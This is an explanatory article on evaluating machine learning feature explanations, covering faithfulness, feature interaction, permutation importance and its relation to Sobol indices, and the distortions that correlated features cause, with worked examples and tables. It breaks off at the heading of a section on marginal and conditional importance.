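# Testing feature explanations by permuting and removing features, and what rank-based scores miss

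## What a feature explanation says and what makes it faithful

A feature explanation lists the inputs that a machine learning model's output depends on, usually with a number for how much each one matters. Hospitals, banks and regulators want such lists because a modern model combines its inputs through many adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it produced a particular output. In the United States, a lender that turns down an application must state its principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed choosing those reasons with a feature explanation method. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines this case in detail.

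Many methods produce these explanations, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of features and 0 means no relation. Explanations therefore need to be tested before anyone relies on them. To do this, researchers shuffle a feature's values across a dataset, remove features from a single input, or plant a known rule in the training data and check whether the explanation identifies the features that the rule uses.

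### Models, features and forms of explanation

A model is a function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). The input consists of features x1, x2 and so on, such as the columns of a table, the word tokens of a text or the pixels of an image. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neural network that predicts whether a critical-care patient will die. Age and existing illnesses are features, and whether the patient dies is the target y. Training adjusts the network until f(x) is close to y on past cases. A loss measures how far f(x) is from y in one case. For example, if the model gives a 0.8 probability of death to a patient who died (y = 1), the squared loss is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The model's error is the average loss over many patients. Some tests of explanations track this error, which requires knowing y, while others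 track only the output f(x).

The most common form of explanation is an attribution, a list with one importance number for each feature. Some methods allow negative numbers and others do not (Subhash, Chen et al., *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, 2022). Sorting the numbers gives a ranking, and keeping the first k entries gives a set of the top k features. For example, if features x1 to x4 have the attribution (0.6, −0.1, 0.3, 0), the ranking from largest to smallest is x1, x3, x4, x2, and the top two are x1 and x3. Ranking by absolute value would put x2 ahead of x4. The ranking doesn't show that x1 counts twice as much as x3, and the top-two set also omits their order.

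An explanation can also be local or global. A global attribution gives age one importance number for the whole model, while a local one gives it a separate number for each patient. For language models, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes local attribution as a relevance score for each word of a single text. Local and global attributions can disagree, since a drug allergy that determines the output for three patients in a thousand can top the local list for those three and still have a global number close to zero.

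### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

Suppose a model reads mammograms and explains each diagnosis with a heat map, a copy of the scan coloured by importance. Haufe and colleagues observe that a radiologist would probably trust a cancer diagnosis based on tissue the radiologist also finds suspicious. But suppose the model actually relies on a mark in the corner of the scan, because the clinic that treats most of the cancers prints one there. (Haufe and colleagues cite a similar real case, an image model with a watermark in its training pictures.) A heat map centred on the tumour would then be plausible but unfaithful, and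 the radiologist may well dismiss a faithful one, centred on the corner, as a software fault.

Agreement with human judgement cannot settle which heat map is right. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who knew how the model reached its output would not need an explanation. Everyone else can only compare the explanation with how they would have decided themselves. The same objection applies to benchmarks in which annotators mark the words that justify the correct answer. Those are the words a model should use, but a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction has to show what went wrong.

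Experts can reject correct explanations as well as accept wrong ones. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure and unrelated to age, but normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease could reject an explanation that lists age, even though the explanation is correct.

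An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a thought experiment in which a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

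There is also some evidence that plausibility and faithfulness can conflict in practice. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, compared explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer phrases. The phrase pairs did best on most of the properties measured, but their better agreement with human annotators came with a lower score on one removal-based measure of faithfulness. This result on one measure does not show that plausible explanations are generally unfaithful, but it does make agreement with annotators a poor substitute for testing the model.

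Plausibility still matters, because people need to understand an explanation to use it. The danger is mistaking plausibility for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who consults a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing explanation for the model's actual basis for the prediction. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, and the practical question is how much it loses, for which models and on which inputs.

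### Three claims in one list

Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, so we can check it only if the explanation makes a definite claim. Shanklin and colleagues argue that feature explanations "do not fix their own claim". Suppose a model rates a restaurant review as positive and the explanation consists of two words, "superb" and "wonderful". This could mean that the output depends on these words, so the score falls if we remove them. It could mean that they suffice, so the score holds up if we remove everything else. Or it could mean only that they rank above the other words.

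One of these claims can be true when the other is false. If the review also contains "delicious", the first two words may be enough for a positive rating, but the rating may stay positive without them because of the third. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both properties formally. For a set S of features, the method keeps their values, draws the values of all other features from a reference distribution, and averages the model's output. S is sufficient if this average is within a small margin ε of the original output. S is necessary if replacing the features in S and keeping the rest brings the average output to within ε of the baseline, which is the model's output when every feature is replaced. This is stricter than requiring the output to depend on S, because a change in the output is not enough if it stays far from the baseline. A sufficient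 set is not necessary if the features outside it can keep the average output more than ε away from the baseline.

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a small case in which each reading favours a different answer. Their model has four binary features, all equal to 1 in the input to be explained, and its score there is 20. Removing a feature means setting it to 0. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Three explanations each name two features:

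| Features named | Drop when each is removed alone | Drop when both are removed | Score when only these two are kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 12 and 3 | 14 | 1 |
| x2 and x3 | 3 and 2 | 15 | 7 |
| x3 and x4 | 2 and 1 | 19 | 6 |

The features with the largest individual effects are x1 and x2. Of the three pairs, the score depends most on x3 and x4, while x2 and x3 come closest to being enough to produce it on their own. Each pair describes the model correctly under one reading and badly under another, so anyone reporting a test has to state which reading it checks for the result to be meaningful.

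In the last row, removing x3 causes a 2-point drop and removing x4 a 1-point drop, but removing both causes a 19-point drop. Nobody could work out the combined drop from the single-feature effects.

### Interaction

Single-feature effects leave out interaction, the part of the combined effect of several features that is not the sum of their separate effects. When features interact, the effect of one depends on the value of another. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) gives the word pairs "not, good" and "not, bad" in film reviews as examples. The word "good" raises the rating on its own and lowers it after "not".

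For two binary features the definition takes one line of arithmetic. When x2 is 1, switching x1 from 0 to 1 changes the output by f(1,1) − f(0,1). When x2 is 0, the same switch changes it by f(1,0) − f(0,0). The interaction is the first change minus the second:

I = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

Swapping the roles of x1 and x2 gives the same number. If the output is the sum of a term that depends only on x1 and a term that depends only on x2, every term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so I is 0. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, uses the same second-order difference for models with many features, comparing the input being explained with rows drawn from the data.

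When both features push the output up, a positive value means that their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. A negative value means that the features are redundant, with each making the other partly or wholly unnecessary. But the sign also depends on the direction in which each feature changes. If x1 goes from 0 to 1 while x2 goes from 1 to 0, I changes sign, although the model is the same. Oh therefore warns that a user cannot tell from an interaction value alone whether one feature stands in for another or switches it off.

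An attribution cannot represent any of this, because it holds one number for each feature and none for pairs. Jacovi and Goldberg state the assumption behind heat maps, which is that different parts of the input contribute independently of one another. They do not endorse this assumption, and they note that others have criticised it.

Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a rejected loan applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, though neither raises it alone. A missed payment independently adds 3, and a run of recent credit enquiries adds 2.5. The Wells Fargo method splits the joint effect evenly, attributing 2 each to credit history and credit use, 3 to the missed payment and 2.5 to the enquiries. A notice with room for two reasons therefore lists the missed payment and the enquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use entry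 alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed item. If that entry was a clerical mistake, nothing on the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

The problem also occurs in real data. Oh studied eight tabular datasets with SHAP, a widely used local attribution method that similarly divides a prediction among the features. In 45 to 57 per cent of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values, the two features acted differently. For example, one affected the prediction on its own and the other only in combination with other features. The exact share depends on the thresholds Oh chose for telling these cases apart.

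### Four rules on two features

Four models illustrate the difference. Each takes ten binary features, x1 to x10, which are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only x1 and x2 affect the output. The first model returns their average, (x1 + x2)/2. AND returns 1 only if both are 1, OR returns 1 if at least one is, and MATCH returns 1 if the two are equal.

| x1 | x2 | Average | AND | OR | MATCH |
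|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Interaction I** | | **0** | **1** | **−1** | **2** |

The formula gives the last row: 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 for the average, 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for AND, 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 for MATCH. The film reviews follow MATCH. Let x1 be 1 when "not" is absent and 0 when it is present, and let x2 be 1 when the adjective is "good" and 0 when it is "bad". Then "good" and "not bad" are positive, "not good" and "bad" are negative, and the rating is positive exactly when x1 and x2 are equal.

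The rules have more in common than the table suggests. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, rewrite AND and OR as a constant, a separate effect for each feature and an interaction term. Let m be 1 when x1 and x2 are equal and −1 when they differ, and let s stand for the separate effects, 0.5(x1 − 0.5) + 0.5(x2 − 0.5). Their method then gives:

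- Average = 0.5 + s
- AND = 0.25 + s + 0.25m
- OR = 0.75 + s − 0.25m
- MATCH = 0.5 + 0.5m

The average, AND and OR have the same separate effects. Under each rule, switching x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.5 on average. The rules differ only in the constant and in the coefficient of m, which is I/4. Under MATCH, the separate effects are zero, and the two features affect the output only through their interaction.

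This is one of several ways to divide up a rule. AND can also be written as x1 times x2, which looks like pure interaction with no separate effects. Lengerich and colleagues stress that such rewritings give the same outputs but invite contradictory interpretations. They therefore assign to interaction only what the separate effects cannot account for, and the result depends on how often each combination of values occurs in the data. The value I does not depend on how the rule is divided, because it is computed directly from the four outputs.

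The correct top two features are x1 and x2 for all four rules. Neither should rank above the other, because swapping them changes no output.

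## How permutation importance works and what it measures

Permutation importance is a global attribution method that gives each feature one score for the whole model. The score is how much the model's average error rises after shuffling that feature's values across the dataset. The error rises if the model relies on the feature for accurate predictions and stays the same if the model doesn't use it. These scores are themselves an explanation of the model, and they can also help check other explanations. An attribution that ranks a feature first looks doubtful if shuffling that feature doesn't raise the error.

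### The algorithm

The procedure needs a trained model, a table with one row for each case and one column for each feature, the correct output y for every row, and a loss. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, the guide to this method in a widely used Python library, describes an algorithm that comes to the following:

1. Run the model on the table and compute its average error.
2. Shuffle the values in one column, leaving y and the other columns as they are.
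3. Run the same model on the altered table and compute the error again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh shuffles of the original column, and average the resulting errors.
5. Subtract the error from step 1. The difference is the feature's score.
6. Restore the column and go on to the next feature.

The library uses measures such as accuracy, for which higher is better, so it subtracts the score after shuffling from the original score, and the difference has the same meaning.

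Most models need a value in every column, so the procedure shuffles a feature instead of deleting it. After a shuffle, the age column of a hospital dataset still contains the same ages in the same proportions, but a 30-year-old patient may now be listed as 80. This breaks the connection between age and the outcome. It also breaks the connection between age and the other features, which causes problems when features are correlated. The procedure doesn't retrain the model, so testing ten features with five shuffles each takes only 50 extra runs through the data.

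### From random forests to any model

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced permutation importance along with the random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote on the answer. Each tree trains on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training data, which leaves out about a third of the cases. These "out-of-bag" cases can serve as the tree's test set. To score a feature, Breiman shuffled its values among each tree's out-of-bag cases, ran the altered cases down the tree and collected the votes. The score was the percentage by which the forest's misclassification rate rose.

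In one example, the forest classified 435 members of the US Congress as Republicans or Democrats by their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. Breiman then trained a new forest on that vote alone, and it misclassified 4.3 per cent of the test cases, about as few as a forest with all 16 votes. Breiman wanted to find out how variables interact to make a forest accurate, which matters in analysing medical experiments, for example, and he called the approach "only a beginning".

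Later software implemented this procedure in several ways. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, examined four packages, each with roughly half a million users in 2020, and found three definitions in wide use. The packages differ in whether they measure the error of each tree and average the differences or measure the error of the whole forest, and in whether they use out-of-bag cases or a separate test set. One package also divides the score by its standard deviation. This can inflate the score of a feature with no influence, because the standard deviation of that score is also close to zero. People use these versions interchangeably, although the resulting scores do not always converge to the same quantity as the dataset grows.

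*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines a form of permutation importance that does not depend on trees. It shuffles the input to the complete model, so it works with any kind of model. The switched error is the expected loss when the feature's value comes from a different, independently drawn case. Model reliance is the switched error divided by the original error. A value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the expected loss, and a value of 1 means that it makes no difference. The paper also allows a version that subtracts the two errors, and shows that many of its results stay similar.

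Several models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. To account for it, Fisher and colleagues choose a class of models and a reference model, and count a model in the class as good if its expected loss is at most ε above the reference model's. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among these good models. No good model relies much on the feature if the highest value is low, and all of them rely on it heavily if the lowest value is high.

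They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They could not inspect COMPAS, so they fitted flexible models to its published scores for people in Broward County, Florida, and asked how much a well-performing model could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion rests on the assumption that at least one good model in their class relies on these features to the same degree as COMPAS does.

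### AND worked by hand

A dataset of four rows is small enough to check every possible shuffle. The rows (x1, x2) are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and y is x1 AND x2, which gives 0, 0, 0 and 1. This example omits the eight features that do not affect the output. The model computes AND exactly, so its original error is 0. The ratio of Fisher and colleagues would require dividing by that error, so importance here is the permuted error minus the original error.

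The x1 column contains two 0s and two 1s, so the 24 ways to shuffle it produce only six different columns, four times each. In the first and third rows, x2 is 0, so the output is 0 regardless of x1. Shuffling can therefore cause errors only in the second and fourth rows, where the output equals the new value of x1.

| New x1 column | Model's outputs | Rows now wrong | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
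| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | none | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | second | 1/4 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | second and fourth | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | none | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | fourth | 1/4 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | second and fourth | 1/2 |

The six losses add up to 3/2, so the average over all shuffles is 1/4. By symmetry, x2 also scores 1/4. Any feature the model doesn't use scores 0, because shuffling it doesn't change the output.

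Fisher and colleagues estimate the switched error by giving each row the x1 value of each of the other rows in turn. On these four rows their estimate is 1/3. An ordinary shuffle sometimes leaves a row with its own value, which multiplies the average by (n − 1)/n for n rows when the original error is 0. With a thousand rows, the two figures differ by a tenth of a per cent.

A shortcut gives the scores of the other rules. When the features are independent fair coins, the shuffled value of x1 differs from the original half the time. When it differs, the output changes by an amount that may depend on x2. The score is therefore half the average squared change:

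- **Average:** the output changes by 0.5 whatever x2 is. The squared change is 1/4 and the score is 1/8.
- **AND:** the output changes by 1 if x2 is 1 and stays the same if x2 is 0. The average squared change is 1/2 and the score is 1/4, as in the table.
- **OR:** the output changes by 1 if x2 is 0 and stays the same if x2 is 1. The score is again 1/4.
- **MATCH:** the output changes by 1 whatever x2 is. The score is 1/2.

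MATCH gets the highest score, although neither of its features affects y on its own. For example, x1 alone doesn't help predict y, because y is 1 in half of the cases with x1 = 0 and in half of those with x1 = 1.

### Twice the total Sobol index

These scores have an exact meaning in sensitivity analysis, the study of how much each input contributes to the variation in a system's output. Variation is usually measured by the variance, the average squared distance of the output from its mean. If the features are independent, the variances of their separate effects and of the interaction terms add up to the variance of the output. The first-order Sobol index of a feature is the variance of its separate effect. According to *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024), Homma and Saltelli proposed the total Sobol index in 1996, which adds the variance of every interaction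 that involves the feature. Many authors divide both indices by the variance of the output, but the undivided versions are more convenient here.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, state the connection in their Proposition 3. If the model predicts perfectly, the loss is squared error and the new values are independent of the other features, the permutation score is twice an index that equals the total Sobol index when the features themselves are independent. The derivation is short:

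1. A perfect model has an original error of 0, and y equals f(x1, x2). If x1′ is the shuffled value, the score is the average of (f(x1, x2) − f(x1′, x2))².
2. Hold x2 fixed. Then x1 and x1′ are two independent draws from the same distribution, and so are the two outputs. The average squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance, because each strays from the common mean independently of the other.
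3. Average over x2. The score is twice the variance that remains, on average, when every feature except x1 is known.

That remaining variance is the total index. Terms without x1 are constant once the other features are known, so they add nothing to it. Every term that contains x1 contributes its whole variance. The same argument holds with more features, with all the others taking the place of x2.

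*Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each choice in a data analysis affects its result, and proves the same relation for a complete grid of equally common combinations. The four rows above are such a grid, so the average over the shuffles is exactly 1/4. Bénard and colleagues credit Gregorutti (2015) with first connecting the random-forest score to the total index. They also show that the relation doesn't require a perfect model, because random noise in y adds the same amount to the error before and after the shuffle, and so cancels out.

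In the previous section's decomposition of the four rules, the separate effect of x1 moves the output 0.25 above or below its mean for the average, AND and OR, which is a variance of 1/16. The interaction term moves it by 0.25 under AND and OR and by 0.5 under MATCH.

| Rule | Variance from x1 alone | Variance from the interaction | Total index of x1 | Permutation score of x1 | Variance of the output |
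|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1/16 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| AND | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| OR | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| MATCH | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The factor of two arises because shuffling a feature gives the model false information, which increases the loss more than withholding the feature would. Under AND, the best prediction from x2 alone is 0 when x2 is 0 and 0.5 when x2 is 1. Its average squared loss is 1/8, which equals the total index. A model with a shuffled x1 still outputs 0 or 1, and its average loss is twice as large. One of the random-forest versions that Bénard and colleagues analysed lacks the factor of two because it shuffles the feature separately for each tree, and averaging over many trees brings the prediction close to 0.5 when x2 is 1.

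### Interactions inside the score

Permutation importance includes a feature's interactions with other features because shuffling the feature also destroys those interactions, according to lecture slides from LMU Munich. This makes the score useful for finding features that matter only in combination. *Screening large-scale association study data* relied on this property in genetics, using random-forest scores to pick out variants that might affect a disease through interactions with one another.

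The score does not show how much of it comes from interaction. Under AND, half of the 1/4 comes from x1 alone and half from x1 and x2 acting together. A rule with no interaction can even produce the same scores as a rule that consists only of interaction. For example, switching x1 changes the sum x1 + x2 by 1 whatever x2 is, so each feature scores 1/2, the same as under MATCH, where neither feature has any effect without the other. *Opinion versus practice regarding the use of rehabilitation services in home care*, which used random-forest scores as an indirect way to allow for interactions, acknowledges that two variables may both score high because of an interaction and that the scores do not show when this has happened.

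AND and OR also get identical scores, because squaring removes the opposite signs of their interactions. The difference matters to anyone acting on the explanation, because setting x1 to 0 always turns AND off but leaves OR on whenever x2 is 1.

Every interaction enters the total index of each feature that takes part in it, so an interaction between two features counts twice and one between three features counts three times. Under AND, the two total indices add up to 1/4, but the variance of the output is only 3/16, and the extra 1/16 is the interaction counted a second time. Under MATCH, the indices add up to twice the variance. Permutation scores are therefore not shares of a whole, and converting them into percentages of the model's performance would be misleading. In principle, someone who also knew the output variance could infer from the excess that some interaction exists. But in a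 model with many features, the excess would not show which features interact, and it would still not distinguish AND from OR.

The first-order index would help here. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) describes a generalization of it called the closed index, which measures the importance of a group of features without their interactions with features outside the group. A group is important if its closed index is large, and unimportant if its total index is small. Under MATCH, x1 has a closed index of 0 and a total index of 1/4, which shows that it matters only through interaction. Shuffling one column at a time can't show this because it gives only the total index.

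### What a score does not establish

Permutation importance measures how much the model's error changes when a feature is shuffled. Error depends on y as well as on the model, so the score can mislead about the model itself. Suppose a model returns x1, and y is a fair coin flip independent of x1. The model is wrong half the time both before and after the shuffle, so x1 scores 0, although the output depends only on x1. If y is always the opposite of x1, the model is wrong every time before the shuffle and half the time after it, so x1 scores −1/2. Fisher and colleagues describe this second case as a model reliance below 1, which can arise when a model treats a feature as positively related to y but the true relation is negative.

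This is why scikit-learn warns that a feature with a low score in a bad model could be very important in a good one, and recommends checking the model's performance on new data first. For less extreme cases, *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) analyses how a model's imperfections affect its importance scores. The same model produces both the original and the shuffled error, so part of the effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The rest depends linearly on the average gap between the model and the best possible one.

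To measure only what the model does, one can leave y out and record how much the outputs change. Fisher and colleagues mention a 2016 paper by Datta and others that measures the expected change in a model's predictions this way. For the model that returns x1, the average squared change in output is 1/2 whatever y is. Borgonovo and colleagues note that half the average squared change, which is the index in their Proposition 3, is 0 only if the model does not depend on the feature.

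A feature can score high in an accurate model and still be unrelated to the outcome. In the blood pressure example of Haufe and colleagues, shuffling age would make the predictions worse, although age is unrelated to the disease. The score also doesn't measure how much accuracy would be lost if the feature were never collected. Measuring that requires training a second model without the feature. Fisher and colleagues call this algorithm reliance because it concerns the training procedure and not either model. The two measures can differ widely. In Breiman's diabetes data, the eighth variable ranked second when shuffled, but adding it to a forest trained on only the top-ranked variable lowered the error only from 29.7 to 29.4 per cent, because the two variables carried some of the same information. Adding the third-ranked variable instead lowered the error to 26.4 per cent.

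The score also does not apply to any single prediction. Under AND, the 1/4 for x1 is an average of 1/2 over the cases with x2 = 1 and 0 over the cases with x2 = 0. For the input 00, switching x1 would not change the output. *Variable importance without impossible data* makes the same point about Sobol indices, which are good global measures but unsuited to a specific input. LMU Munich's *Partial and Individual Permutation Feature Importance* describes curves that break the score down by individual case and can help uncover interactions, but the usual output of one number per feature does not include them.

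### Choice of loss

The link to the total Sobol index holds for squared loss. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) presents a generalised total index for any loss, but the permutation score need not be twice that index. Absolute loss is the distance between the output and y. With this loss, the average, AND and OR all score 1/4, and MATCH scores 1/2. Squared loss separates the average from AND because it penalises one error of 1 more heavily than two errors of 0.5, whereas absolute loss penalises them equally. Logarithmic loss would be unusable for AND, because the loss is infinite when a model gives a probability of 0 to something that then happens.

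The scikit-learn guide compares three measures on a linear model of diabetes progression, with 30 shuffles for each feature. It lists only features whose mean score is more than two standard deviations above zero:

| Feature | Loss of R² (share of variance explained) | Rise in mean squared error | Rise in mean absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| s5 (a blood measurement) | 0.204 | 1,014 | 0.081 |
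| Body mass index | 0.176 | 873 | 0.064 |
| Blood pressure | 0.088 | 439 | 0.029 |
| Sex | 0.056 | 277 | not listed |

The features rank in the same order in every column, but sex does not pass the threshold for percentage error. The first two columns must agree because R² is a rescaled mean squared error. The drops in R² add up to 0.524, which is more than the model's original R² of 0.356. The model is linear and has no interactions that could be counted twice, so a likely reason is that shuffling doubles the loss.

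The guide advises particular care when one class is rare. Suppose 1 patient in 100 has a disease and a model identifies it without error from a single blood test. Shuffling the test results reduces the share of sick patients the model finds from 100 to 1 per cent, but accuracy only falls from 100 to about 98 per cent, so the test looks like a minor feature when importance is measured by accuracy.

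Dividing the error after permutation by the original error, instead of subtracting, leaves the order of the features unchanged for one model and one loss, but it makes the same increase in error look larger in a more accurate model. An increase of 0.10 gives a ratio of 2 if the original error was 0.10, and a ratio of 11 if it was 0.01.

### Training data or held-out data

Suppose a model has memorised its training cases by their patient numbers. Shuffling those numbers in the training data makes its predictions much worse, so the feature gets a high score. On new patients, the numbers don't help the model predict, so shuffling them makes little difference and the score is about 0. Both scores are correct. The training score measures how much the model relied on the feature to fit its training cases, while the score on new patients measures how much the feature helps it predict new cases.

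LMU Munich's *PFI* argues for using held-out data because the score is built from the model's error, and error measured on training data is too low. According to scikit-learn, a feature that is important on the training set but not on held-out data may cause overfitting, where the model fits accidents of its training cases. Comparing the two scores can therefore be informative. Bénard and colleagues point out that holding data back leaves the model fewer cases to learn from. Using out-of-bag cases avoids this, but only for forests and similar models. Fisher and colleagues prove that with enough data and a sufficiently restricted class of models, the score on the training data comes close to the true one, so a separate sample is not always necessary.

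### Number of repeats

In the AND example, a single shuffle gives 0, 1/4 or 1/2, each with a probability of one third. A result of 0 would wrongly suggest that the model ignores x1. This problem shrinks quickly as the dataset grows. With 1,000 rows, 250 for each combination of x1 and x2, single-shuffle results have a standard deviation of about 0.011 around 1/4, and averaging five shuffles reduces this to about 0.005.

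By default, scikit-learn shuffles each feature five times, according to the copy of its source code that Debian distributes. Small datasets need more shuffles. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026), which analysed 86 results on the accuracy of models based on satellite data, shuffled each feature 200 times in every fold of its cross-validation. Fisher and colleagues instead remove the randomness by pairing every row with every other row. This takes n(n − 1) evaluations for n rows, so for large datasets they suggest splitting the data into two halves and swapping the feature's values between them.

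Repeating the permutation more times makes the score more precise for the given model and rows, but it does not reduce the uncertainty from having a limited sample of cases or from a training process that might have produced a different model. Fisher and colleagues address the sampling uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many datasets drawn at random from the original one.

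## What goes wrong when features are correlated

The scores in the previous section are for independent features, but real features are usually correlated. For example, tall people weigh more, and larger houses have more rooms. Correlation causes two problems for permutation importance. Shuffling one column creates combinations that the data never contain, such as an adult two metres tall who weighs 15 kilograms, so part of the score comes from predictions on inputs unlike anything in the training data. Correlated features also share some information, so when one is shuffled, the model can still get part of the lost information from the other. Restricting the shuffle to realistic combinations avoids the strange inputs, but it makes each of the overlapping features look less important.

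### A duplicated feature

Suppose x2 is an exact copy of x1, because a table contains the same measurement twice. Both are 0 in half of the rows and 1 in the rest. The model returns their average and y equals that average, so the original error is 0. With squared loss, the score depends on the kind of shuffle:

- Shuffling x1 alone changes its value in about half of the rows, and each change moves the output by 0.5. The score is half of 0.25, or 1/8. Shuffling x2 alone also gives 1/8.
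- Shuffling both together, so that each row receives a matching pair from some row, moves the output by 1 in about half of the rows. The score is 1/2.
- Shuffling x1 only among rows with the same x2 changes nothing, because those rows all have the same x1. The score is 0.

All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The 1/8 measures how strongly the output responds to the x1 column while x2 keeps its value, which is a fact about the model's formula. The 1/2 measures how much the model's accuracy depends on the information in the two columns together. The 0 measures what x1 adds for someone who already knows x2. If a report gave only this last number for each feature, both scores would be 0, and readers might conclude that neither feature matters, even though the model uses only these two.

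Other models produce exactly the same outputs on this dataset and get different scores:

| Model | x1 alone | x2 alone | Both as a pair | x1 among rows with the same x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 |
| AND | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| OR | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

These models differ only on the inputs 01 and 10, which never occur. No amount of such data could show which model is right on those inputs, so what a trained model does on them depends on the training procedure. Yet the scores for shuffling one column come entirely from these inputs. MATCH outputs 1 in every row, because x1 always equals x2, but shuffling x1 alone still gives a score of 1/2.

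### Predictions outside the data

Hooker and Mentch (2019; published in 2021 with Zhou) argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* that this kind of extrapolation makes permutation importance misleading. They point out that if a model includes both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling one of the two columns means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

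They tested the argument on simulated data with ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. Features x1 to x5 have a weight of 1, x6 has a weight of 0, and x7 to x10 have weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All features are independent except x1 and x2, whose correlation they varied. For each level of correlation, they generated 50 datasets of 2,000 cases, trained a linear model, a random forest and a small neural network on each, and ranked the features by permutation importance.

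With no correlation, all three models gave the correct order, including the tie among the first five features. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same weight as x1 and x2, and often above x9, which has a larger weight. The linear model kept the correct order. Hooker and Mentch prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected score is twice the squared weight times the feature's variance, whatever the correlation. They conclude that the distortion occurs only when features are correlated and the model is flexible, a combination they describe as very common. In a variant with datasets of 100 to 5,000 cases, more data removed the distortion when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

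A simpler simulation shows how a forest goes wrong. The outcome is x1 plus noise, and x2 has no influence, but x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, so the data lie close to the diagonal of a square. A decision tree divides the square into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each one. A rectangle that covers an empty corner must reach the diagonal to contain any cases. Some rectangles extend vertically and contain cases whose x1 is similar to that of points in the corner, which gives a good prediction. Others extend horizontally and contain cases with a similar x2 but a very different x1. The forest's output in the empty corners therefore depends on x2, and shuffling x2 moves many cases there, which increases its score. A hundred neural networks trained on such data disagreed widely in the corners, and these fluctuations also increase the scores.

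The choice of method can change practical conclusions. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features with a random forest. Temperature looked important under the usual permutation score but quite unimportant when they trained a new forest after each shuffle. They warn that someone using the usual score to select features might have kept temperature and discarded the year.

Extrapolation also limits the theory described earlier. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* shows that part of a model's imperfection cancels out of its importance scores. For ordinary shuffling, this result also assumes that the data cover the combinations of feature values that shuffling creates.

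### Marginal and conditional importance

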